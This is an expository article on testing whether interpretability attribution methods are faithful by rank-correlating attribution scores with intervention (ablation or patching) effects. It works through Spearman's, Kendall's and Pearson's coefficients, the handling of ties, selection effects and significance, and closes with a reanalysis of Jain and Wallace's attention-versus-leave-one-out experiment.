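# Rank correlation between attribution and intervention scores as a test of whether interpretability methods are faithful

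## What attribution scores and intervention scores measure

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Many interpretability methods give each component of a network or its input an attribution score, a number meant to express how much that component mattered to an output. A component can be a word in a sentence, a pixel, a whole layer or some smaller unit inside the network. Researchers can check a component's importance more directly by removing or altering it, running the network again and recording how much the output changes. The size of that change is the component's intervention score. If an attribution method works, removing or altering the components it ranks highest should change the output most. A common test of these methods is therefore the rank correlation between the attribution and intervention scores, which ranges from 1, when both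 put the components in the same order, to −1, when the orders are opposite.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The rank correlation is meant to test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose engineers train a second network to explain a model's predictions, using explanations written by people as training data. Its text will probably convince readers, but nothing in its training makes the text match what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

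*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people's opinion or by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators marked. Neither method tests faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the specific words and punctuation marks were chosen at random.

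So the test has to involve the model and exclude human opinion. A simple version, erasure, deletes the words with the highest scores and checks whether the prediction changes. Rank correlation extends this from the top few components to the whole list. It also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so every method will fail on some input, and a test that rejected a method over one counterexample would reject them all.

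*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that papers use the same term for different properties and several terms for the same property. "Fidelity", for example, often means faithfulness but sometimes means stability. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and these proxies can disagree, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses.

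*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the definition of faithfulness closest to the correlation test, with two conditions. "Agreement" requires the attribution scores to predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance. "Validity" requires the model's training to have covered the altered states that those interventions create, because otherwise the measured effect may reflect only how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training. Under this definition, an attribution can be faithful only with respect to a particular model, family of interventions and tolerance.

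### Attribution scores

**Attention weights.** Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and units called attention heads move information between token positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it can draw on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the formula as

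A = softmax(QᵀK / √d)

where Q and K hold two learned vectors for every position (the "query" and the "key"), d is the length of those vectors, and softmax turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1. The weight on a word then serves as the word's score. It costs nothing extra, since the model computes it anyway. But attention is only one of the routes by which a word can affect an output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made this objection about an older kind of network, in which a word could also act through a memory cell and a recurrent state.

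**Gradient times input.** The gradient is the rate at which the output S changes as a component xᵢ changes by a tiny amount. Multiplying it by the component's own value gives the score

xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates gradients with a savings model, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where C is the capital in ten years and x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher. If someone puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100, so the first ranks higher. Removing either investment would lower C by exactly its gradient-times-input score, as removing an input would in any linear model.

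Neural networks are not linear, so gradient times input can be zero even when setting the input to zero would change the output substantially. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, but setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

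**Integrated Gradients.** Their remedy is to average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the previous example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the true change. In general the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough to approximate the integral.

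This kind of attribution requires someone to choose a baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each variable gets a score of ½. With (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are valid because they compare the input with different baselines.

**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Add the components one at a time in some order, note how much the output changes when component i arrives, and average that change over all possible orders. With d components this comes to

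φᵢ = Σ_S ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where S runs over every set of components without i, and v(S) is the output to expect when only the components in S are known. For a linear model with independent inputs the sum shrinks to wᵢ(xᵢ − E(xᵢ)), the component's weight times its distance from its average. For anything more complicated there are 2ᵈ sets to evaluate, and practical versions sample or approximate.

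Many versions of SHAP rerun the model with some inputs replaced, as an intervention does. SHAP scores are still attributions, because they average over many combinations of inputs rather than measuring the effect of removing one component while keeping everything else. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows the difference. Let the output be min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives each ½. Setting either input to zero on its own lowers the output by 1, so single removals produce a tie, as Shapley does. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the preference between the two attributions somewhat subjective, but a test against single removals favours Shapley here.

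**Direct contribution** is an attribution score for the components of a transformer. Each attention block and each feed-forward block (MLP) adds a vector to a running total called the residual stream. The final vector h is the embedded input plus the sum of every component's output cₖ. If the model's output is a weighted sum w·h, component k contributes w·cₖ to it. (This formula ignores a normalisation step that rescales the total.) However, w·cₖ leaves out everything a component does by changing the input of later components. An early layer may add almost nothing to the total directly and still supply what all the later layers depend on. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for models that grade answers, distinguishes attribution, which measures a component's contribution to the final score, from intervention, which measures whether the score depends on that component to stay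 high.

### Interventions

Barez and colleagues write the intervention score of a component on an input x as

s = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with the component replaced))

where f is the model and M, the readout, reduces its output to a single number. Interventions differ mainly in what goes in the component's place.

Researchers intervene on a word in the input by deleting it or replacing it with a neutral token. They intervene on a component inside the network by replacing its activation, which is the value or values it produces on a given input. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, so the component still produces something typical but carries no information about the current input.

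Activation patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a second input. A researcher might run a model on "The film was wonderful" and on "The film was awful", then run the first sentence again with one attention head's activation copied from the second. If the output becomes more negative, that head carried some of the information that separates the two sentences.

Steering adds a chosen amount α to an activation a instead of replacing it. It measures the effect of increasing a component's activation, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the component. For example, if a component's activation on a sentence is already zero, zero ablation changes nothing, but steering may change the output a lot.

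### Why researchers compare the two

Although interventions measure the effect itself, researchers also use attribution because it takes less computation. Changing components one at a time takes at least one run of the model per component, whereas a gradient method needs one or a few passes regardless of the number of components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the same few techniques work for input features and internal parts, so the trade-off is the same for both. Ancona and colleagues mention a removal method that could take hours for a single image. The difference matters a good deal when searching for a circuit, a subset of components proposed to carry out a particular task. There can be very many connections between components, and testing them directly takes a forward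 pass for each. Barez and colleagues describe a gradient estimate (the form of attribution patching that scores connections) that covers all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

Attribution scores take less compute than intervention scores, but they are useful only if the two are similar, which can't be known in advance. They can differ because a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while removal is a large one. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared two low-compute ways to predict whether ablating a learned feature would push a model's output up or down. Among ablations that had any effect, predictions from gradients got the direction right in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's activations, got it right in 17–35%, which is worse than chance.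 The ablations were needed to find out which method's scores to use.

Sundararajan and colleagues considered several empirical tests of attribution and concluded that none could separate three sources of a bad result: a faulty attribution method, a misbehaving model, and an artefact of the altered input. They therefore turned to mathematical axioms. Their conclusion is a serious objection to comparing attribution scores with intervention scores. But although axioms constrain a method, they cannot show that its scores predict what happens when somebody edits the model, which is often what the reader of an explanation wants to know. The objection is better taken as a warning that a low correlation does not by itself show where the fault lies.

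### The four choices that define a test

A correlation between attribution and intervention scores depends on four decisions: which components to score, which attribution method to use, which intervention and readout to check it against, and which correlation coefficient to compute. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) made all four in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, a study of sentence classification. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and sentences from SST-2, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, each positive or negative.

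Xie and Al-Moubayed scored learned features at layer 7 of the model, which a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into many separate features) had extracted. Their main comparison covers 116 of the 32,768 features, those that passed a filter for being active often enough and relevant to sentiment. Scoring the words of each review instead would have been a different test. The selection of features also matters. They point out that keeping only the features with the largest SHAP scores narrows the range of those scores and so artificially lowers the correlation.

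The main attribution method, SHAP, needs a function to explain. Here that function was a small classifier trained to predict a review's sentiment from the features. The SHAP scores therefore describe the classifier, while the interventions act on GPT-2. If the classifier and GPT-2 use the features differently, the correlation will be lower even when SHAP describes the classifier perfectly.

They intervened in two ways, setting a feature to zero or adding to it. The readout was the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next words:

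Δ = logit("wonderful") − logit("awful")

The intervention score here depends on the difference between the model's scores for the two words, measured at the end of the sentence before and after each edit. A feature that raised both words' scores equally would get an intervention score of zero, however much it changed the rest of the model's output.

The coefficient was Spearman's ρ, which, like the alternative Kendall's τ, depends only on the order of the scores. This is useful because attribution and intervention scores rarely share a scale. In the x₁x₂ example above, removing either variable lowers the output by 1, while Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) assigns each variable ½, but both methods give the two variables equal scores. The correlation can be computed across features or across inputs. Xie and Al-Moubayed's main comparison runs across features, which tests whether the method identifies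 the features that matter more. Barez and colleagues define their measure of agreement across inputs, for a fixed set of components, which tests whether the method identifies the inputs on which those components matter.

This choice also includes whether to keep the signs of the scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed ρ on the absolute values of the scores to measure importance faithfulness, and on the signed scores to measure directional faithfulness. A method that got the size of every effect right but the direction wrong would score 1 for importance faithfulness and −1 for directional faithfulness.

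## How rank correlation turns two lists into one number

Suppose each of n components has two scores, with aᵢ the attribution score and sᵢ the intervention score of component i. A correlation coefficient reduces these 2n numbers to one. Three coefficients are in common use, and they can differ widely on the same scores.

### Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ

Pearson's r measures how close the points (aᵢ, sᵢ) come to lying on a straight line:

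r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

where ā and s̄ are the averages of the two lists. Multiplying every attribution by 100, or adding 5 to each, leaves r unchanged, so the lists need not share a unit. But r does depend on the relative sizes of the scores within each list, and one very large score can largely determine it.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. The researcher replaces the largest score in each list with 1, the next with 2 and so on, and then applies the formula above. If no two scores in a list are equal, this simplifies to

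ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between component i's two ranks. Since only the order counts, ρ ignores how far apart the scores were: a gap between 10 and 1 counts the same as a gap between 0.3 and 0.2. Because the formula squares the differences, one component that is ten places out lowers ρ as much as a hundred components that are one place out.

Kendall's τ compares components two at a time. If C pairs have the same order in both lists and D pairs have opposite orders, then

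τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the two lists put 70% of the pairs in the same order and 30% in the opposite order. Like ρ, τ depends only on the order of the scores, not their sizes.

Values of r, ρ and τ can't be compared directly. When both lists follow a normal distribution, τ equals (2/π) arcsin r, so an r of 0.6 corresponds to a τ of 0.41 and a ρ of 0.58. For large samples of unrelated scores, ρ is one and a half times τ. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) traces this result back to 1944. A τ of 0.2 in one paper may therefore show at least as much agreement as a ρ of 0.3 in another.

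### An example with five components

Here are five components with made-up scores.

| Component | Attribution | Rank | Effect | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0. The four pairs that include A have the same order in both lists, and the other six have opposite orders, so τ = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. The fraction for r is 65.8/66.1 = 0.995.

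This attribution method would work well for finding which component matters, since both lists put A far ahead of everything else. The rank coefficients are low because six of the ten pairs involve only B, C, D and E, whose effects all lie between 0.2 and 0.5. But r isn't always the better measure, because A supplies 80% of its numerator. Without A, r falls to −0.90, while ρ and τ both fall to −1. An r of 0.995 would therefore badly mislead a reader who wanted to choose between B and E.

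Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) use a similar example in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* to argue for replacing rank correlation with r. They compare two attribution methods rather than attribution and intervention, but the arithmetic is the same. For the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great," both methods give "great" a high score (1.00 and 0.80). They score the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06, but in opposite orders. Here τ is −0.43 and r is 0.99.

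They also compared real attribution methods on four text-classification datasets, found that r was consistently higher than τ, and took this as evidence that τ penalises trivial differences. This evidence is weaker than the example, because r normally exceeds τ anyway. For Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP on a recurrent network, Jukić and colleagues report r values of 0.78, 0.87, 0.85 and 0.94. If the scores were normally distributed, the corresponding τ values would be about 0.57, 0.67, 0.65 and 0.78. The actual values were 0.62, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.68, so only the last was lower than expected. This check is rough, because attribution scores are rarely normally distributed.

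The pattern in the five-component example also occurs in large models. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied how language models complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. For each of the 5,120 attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B, they measured the head's effect by activation patching and estimated it from gradients by attribution patching. Between the estimates and the measured effects, r was 0.983 but ρ was only 0.60. The agreement was good enough to pick out a small set of important heads, which was what they needed, since the two methods' top 20 heads overlapped by 95%, but they said the complete rankings were not interchangeable.

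### Measures that give more weight to the top

Top-k overlap is the share of one list's k highest components that are also among the k highest in the other list. In the five-component example, it is 100% for k = 1, 50% for k = 2, 33% for k = 3 and 75% for k = 4. Two random orderings of n components share k/n of their top k on average, so the overlap is below the 60% expected by chance at k = 3 and slightly below the expected 80% at k = 4. For Pinier and colleagues' top 20 heads, the overlap expected by chance is only 0.4%. They also reported the overlap for the top 50 (90%) and the top 150 (91%), which guards against choosing a k that happens to look good.

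Top-k overlap ignores order within the top k and everything below it. Weighted τ covers all pairs but gives more weight to those near the top. A common choice is to weight the pair of components ranked p and q by 1/p + 1/q. The coefficient is the total weight of pairs in the same order in both lists, minus the total weight of pairs in opposite orders, divided by the total weight of all pairs. In the example this gives (5.28 − 3.85)/9.13 = 0.16, compared with −0.2 for ordinary τ. Multiplying 1/p by 1/q instead of adding them gives 0.37, so a weighted τ is hard to interpret unless the paper states the weights.

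A ranking can have a low ρ over the whole list and still contain some useful information at the top. Pinier and colleagues also gave each head a "brain score", which measures how closely its responses to eight patterns resembled human brain recordings. Across 17 models, the average ρ between brain scores and patching scores was 0.017. But when they removed heads in order of brain score, accuracy over the first 30% of removals fell further than with random removals in 15 of the 17 models. The extra loss peaked at 12.8 percentage points, compared with 42.6 points when heads were removed in order of patching score. The correlation and removal results may differ partly because they used different interventions. The patching scores estimate the effect of restoring one head on a corrupted prompt, whereas the removals set many heads to zero at once on intact prompts.

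None of these measures tests whether an attribution has the right size. Barez and colleagues propose two measures of faithfulness that differ on this point. "Intervention-effect agreement" is a correlation, either r or ρ, between a(S, x) and s(S, x), the attribution and intervention scores of a chosen set of components S on an input x. "Effect-size error" is the average absolute difference between the two:

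EffectError = E |a(S, x) − s(S, x)|

They average over inputs, but the same calculation works across components. In the five-component example, the differences are 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average to an error of 0.46. Doubling all the attributions would leave r, ρ and τ unchanged but raise the error to 2.72. The error is a sensible measure for attribution patching, which is meant to estimate the effect itself, but not for attention weights, which add up to 1 whatever the output's unit. Barez and colleagues suggest normalised or rank-based measures when the scales differ.

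### Signed and absolute scores

A component can push an output up or down, and ranking signed scores can lead to the opposite conclusion from ranking their absolute values. For example, six components might have attributions (6, 4, 2, −1, −3, −5) and effects (2, 4, 6, −5, −3, −1). The signed scores give ρ = 0.54, which is positive only because the method separates the components that raise the output from those that lower it. Within each group, its order is exactly backwards. The absolute values give ρ = −0.83 because the method gives its largest scores to the components with the smallest effects.

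Absolute values are better suited to finding the components to inspect or edit first, and signed values to predicting what an edit will do. Some attribution scores, such as attention weights, are never negative, so they can't predict the direction of an effect. These scores should be compared with absolute effects, because correlating them with signed effects would penalise them for not predicting direction.

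The sign of a signed coefficient also depends on how the ablation effect is defined. Researchers may record it as the original output minus the new one, so that a positive number means the component supported the output, or as the new output minus the original. Switching conventions turns a signed ρ of 0.6 into −0.6 and leaves the absolute version unchanged, so it helps to check the paper's definition before interpreting a negative signed result.

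### Ties

Many interventions, such as zero ablation of an inactive feature, have no effect, so the components they target tie with a score of zero. The standard treatment gives tied components the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, so three components tied for places 4 to 6 all receive rank 5.

Ties can make a coefficient of 1 impossible. Suppose that 90 of 100 components have an effect of zero and the other ten have distinct effects. An attribution method ranks those ten first, in the correct order, but gives small, distinct scores to the other 90. With averaged ranks, ρ is 0.52. The shortcut formula with d² is invalid when there are ties, and would give 0.64. Without an adjustment for ties, τ is 0.19, because 4,005 of the 4,950 pairs are tied in effect and add nothing to the numerator.

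Pohle and colleagues compare several adjustments. The version of Kendall's coefficient that most software reports, τ-b, divides by a smaller number that allows for ties in each list. It gives 0.44 here, which is still well short of 1. Goodman and Kruskal's γ discards every pair with a tie in either list:

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

For this method γ is 1, which seems right because no order among the 90 inert components could be correct. But γ uses fewer pairs, so it varies more by chance. With these 100 components, Pohle and colleagues' variance formula implies that γ would fall within about 0.36 of zero 95% of the time if the method's scores were unrelated to the effects. The corresponding range for τ without ties is ±0.13.

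Two shortcuts for handling ties make the problem worse. Some code breaks ties by the components' position in the file. Files usually list components layer by layer, so the 90 inert components would be ranked by layer, and an attribution method whose scores happen to rise or fall with depth would appear to predict their effects. The other shortcut is to drop components with no effect, which leaves ten components in this example and removes the test of whether the method can tell active components from inert ones. Rounding errors can also turn ties into tiny differences, such as effects of 0.0000001 and 0.0000002, and ρ and τ treat the resulting order as real.

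### Choosing which components to score

Interventions take a lot of compute, so researchers often measure their effects only for components that already look interesting. Barez and colleagues' evaluation protocol, for instance, starts by computing attribution scores and selecting components of interest, such as those with high scores. If researchers then compute the correlation across only the selected components, it suffers from the narrowed range that Xie and Al-Moubayed warned about, which statisticians call range restriction.

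Suppose that the relation between the two scores is linear with equal scatter throughout, and that r is the correlation across all components. Let u be the standard deviation of the attributions among the selected components divided by the standard deviation among all of them. The correlation among the selected components is then

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If attributions are normally distributed and r is 0.6 across all components, keeping only the top half by attribution score lowers r to 0.41, and keeping only the top tenth lowers it to 0.29. The attribution method is as good as before. Both r and ρ fall because the selected components have similar attributions, so differences in attribution explain less of the variation in their effects.

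The distortion is largest for the method whose scores are used for the selection, which can make a comparison between methods misleading. Suppose two methods each correlate at 0.6 with the effects and at 0.3 with each other. If a researcher keeps only the top tenth by the first method's scores, the first method's correlation with the effects drops to 0.29, while the second's drops only to 0.56. The second method then looks much better, although the two correlated equally well with the effects before the selection.

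Other ways of selecting components change the coefficient in other directions. Choosing the tenth of components with the largest *absolute* attributions keeps both the strongly positive and the strongly negative ones, which widens the range of the signed scores and raises a signed correlation of 0.6 to 0.84. Choosing components in the top tenth of *either* list makes two unrelated lists appear negatively correlated, with a ρ of about −0.67, because most components that qualify on one list have ordinary scores on the other. A random sample of components avoids all of these problems, but it uses many interventions on components that do very little.

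### Averaging scores or averaging correlations

So far each component has had one attribution and one effect. In practice researchers compute both on many inputs, which gives two tables with a row for each component and a column for each input. There are several ways to get one number out of them. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, set out the two main ones for a different problem, testing whether automatic scores for text summaries match human ratings. Their rows are summarisation systems, but the formulas carry over. With M inputs, they are

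ρ of averages = ρ( (1/M) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ , (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ )

average of ρ = (1/M) Σⱼ ρ( aᵢⱼ , sᵢⱼ )

where each ρ runs over the components i, and j numbers the inputs.

The average of ρ across inputs and the ρ of averaged scores can disagree completely. Suppose that on one input three components have attributions (5, 3, 1) and effects (3, 2, 1), and on another they have attributions (1, 2, 3) and effects (10, 20, 30). On each input ρ is 1, so the average of ρ is 1. The averaged attributions are (3, 2.5, 2) and the averaged effects are (6.5, 11, 15.5), so the ρ of averages is −1. The second input dominates the averaged effects because its effects are much larger, but it doesn't dominate the averaged attributions.

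More often, averaging raises the coefficient by cancelling noise. If the attributions are (3, 2, 1) on both inputs and the effects are (2, 3, 1) on one and (3, 1, 2) on the other, ρ is 0.5 on each input, but the ρ of averages is 1. Such a method would identify the components that matter for the task in general but would be only moderately accurate about any single prediction. A paper that reports only the ρ of averages has not shown that its method explains individual outputs.

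The ranking can also depend on whether we take absolute values before or after averaging over inputs. A component that raises the output by 5 on half the inputs and lowers it by 5 on the other half has an average effect of 0 and an average absolute effect of 5. It would rank last if we take absolute values after averaging, and might rank first if we take them before.

Barez and colleagues' intervention-effect agreement correlates the same tables along a row, so a high value does not mean that the method ranks components correctly. One can also pool every cell of the tables into one long list, but this mixes differences between components with differences between inputs. A method could then get a high correlation just by giving larger scores on inputs where all effects are large.

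### How much of a coefficient could be chance

Two unrelated lists rarely give a ρ of exactly zero. Five components can be ordered in 120 ways, and five of those orders give a ρ of 0.9 or more against any fixed list. Chance alone would produce a result that looks excellent about once in 24 attempts.

For longer lists, Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), gives an approximation. It stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that z roughly follows a normal distribution, with a standard error (SE) of about √(1.06/(n − 3)). If the true ρ is zero, 95% of samples should give a value within ±tanh(1.96 × SE), where tanh reverses the transformation. For τ, the standard error is √(0.437/(n − 4)).

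| Number of components | 95% range for ρ | 95% range for τ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.45 | ±0.31 |
| 64 | ±0.25 | ±0.17 |
| 116 | ±0.19 | ±0.12 |
| 1,000 | ±0.06 | ±0.04 |

With 20 components, a ρ of 0.4 is compatible with no relation. An observed ρ of 0.8 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.92. For Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120 heads, the range expected with no relation is only about ±0.03, so a correlation far too small to be useful could still be statistically significant.

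Pohle and colleagues warn that the constant 1.06 comes from an approximation for normally distributed data that later work found inaccurate, and they estimate the variance from the data instead. When the true ρ is zero and there are no ties, their result implies an only slightly different range of ±1.96/√n, which is ±0.44, ±0.25 and ±0.18 for the first three rows.

A more serious problem is that all these formulas assume n independent draws from a larger population, and components of one network are seldom independent. Attention heads in the same layer receive the same input, and several learned features may respond to nearly the same thing. If 116 features consisted of 29 groups of four near-copies, they would carry about as much information as 29 features, and the range would be ±0.38 instead of ±0.19. The components are usually not a random sample either. Xie and Al-Moubayed filtered their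 116 features, so even a correct interval would describe only features that pass the filter. When a researcher scores every head in a model, there is no larger population of heads to generalise to, so the remaining sampling uncertainty comes from the choice of inputs.

Bootstrapping can separate these sources of uncertainty. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, recomputes the coefficient, and does this many times to see how much the result varies. Deutsch and colleagues resampled systems, inputs, or both. To test the resulting intervals, they split their systems and inputs in half, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. For Pearson correlations of averaged scores on three datasets, Fisher intervals did so 72%, 87% and 85% of the time. Resampling only inputs gave 58%, 70% and 68%,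 and resampling both gave 82%, 98% and 94%.

The held-out correlation has sampling error too, so if both halves are equally noisy, a correct 95% interval contains the other half's value only about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, these percentages show that the intervals from resampling inputs alone were clearly too narrow, while the Fisher intervals were not clearly so. Resampling only inputs left out the variation between systems, and the held-out half contained new systems. Resampling only inputs may be right for a study that scores all the heads of one model, since the heads stay the same. A study that scores a sample of features to judge a method on all of them needs to resample both features and inputs, and to resample near-copies together as a group.

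## Attention weights compared with leaving words out

Rank correlation became a well-known test of faithfulness in 2019, through a dispute about attention weights. Researchers often highlighted the most heavily weighted words in a text and presented them as an explanation of the model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) knew of no formal test of whether the highlighted words were responsible for the output, so they conducted one in *Attention is not Explanation*.

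### Jain and Wallace's experiment

Their models had one attention layer with a single weight for each word, unlike a current transformer with its many layers and heads. An encoder first turns each word t into a hidden state hₜ, a list of numbers. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight αₜ, and the model computes its prediction ŷ from the weighted sum h̄:

h̄ = Σₜ αₜhₜ

ŷ = σ(θ·h̄)

where θ is a set of learned weights and σ turns the result into probabilities.

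Jain and Wallace's main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state can carry information from every word. For comparison, they also used an "average" encoder, which computes each hidden state only from the word at its position. They trained models on twelve tasks: seven text classification tasks, four question answering tasks, and SNLI, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

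Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other scores for each word. The first was the absolute value of the gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The second was leave-one-out, an intervention that deletes the word, reruns the model and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. Neither score has a sign, which suits a comparison with attention weights. For each text, they computed Kendall's τ between the attention weights and each score across the words, then averaged τ over the texts. The results therefore measure how well attention ranks the words behind individual predictions.

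| Task | Average length in tokens | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Texts with a significant leave-one-out τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 47% / 47% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 99% / 98% |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 44% / 69% |
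| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 28% / 51% |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 80% / 73% |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 100% / 100% |
| Anaemia (hospital records) | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 100% / 100% |
| CNN (questions on news articles) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 95% |
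| bAbI 1 (questions on simple stories) | 8 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 45% |
| bAbI 2 | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 40% |
| bAbI 3 | 421 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 94% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 14 | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.44 | 60% / 59% / 61% |

Slashes separate the classes within a task. With the BiLSTM, the average τ between attention and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. For negative SST sentences it was 0.34, which means the two rankings put about two-thirds of word pairs in the same order.

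The last column mostly reflects document length, as Jain and Wallace noted. SST and IMDB have nearly the same average τ, but τ is significant for about half of the SST sentences and almost all of the IMDB reviews. For a 19-word sentence, unrelated scores would give a τ within about ±0.32 of zero 95% of the time, so an average of 0.33 is right at the threshold. For a 179-word review, the range is only ±0.10. Every hospital record has a significant τ because the records are very long, even though their correlations are modest.

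Gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than either did with BiLSTM attention. On average, τ between gradients and leave-one-out was more than 0.2 higher than τ between attention and leave-one-out, with SNLI the only exception. Attention's τ with leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher with the averaging encoder than with the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's hidden states were the cause. A heatmap displays attention weights on words, but the weights apply to hidden states, and each BiLSTM hidden state may contain information from the whole text.

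With the averaging encoder, some of the agreement follows from the arithmetic of the model. Leaving out word t changes θ·h̄ by

αₜ/(1 − αₜ) × θ·(h̄ − hₜ)

so the attention weight is a factor in the effect of every word, important or not. The other factor is how far the word's own hidden state departs from the weighted average. The gradient, with attention held fixed, also contains αₜ as a factor. In a BiLSTM, deleting a word changes the hidden states and attention weights of the remaining words too, so a word with almost no attention can have a large effect.

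Jain and Wallace noted, as an objection to their own results, that most words in a text have little effect, so random differences among them could have lowered τ. They doubted this explanation because such noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, and the correlations for the averaging encoder. Neither argument rules out noise, because gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to a word, so they can agree even about small effects, and the averaging encoder builds attention into every word's effect. The comparisons suggest that BiLSTM attention fails to reproduce a real order among the words. It may still find the few most important ones, as Jain and Wallace acknowledged.

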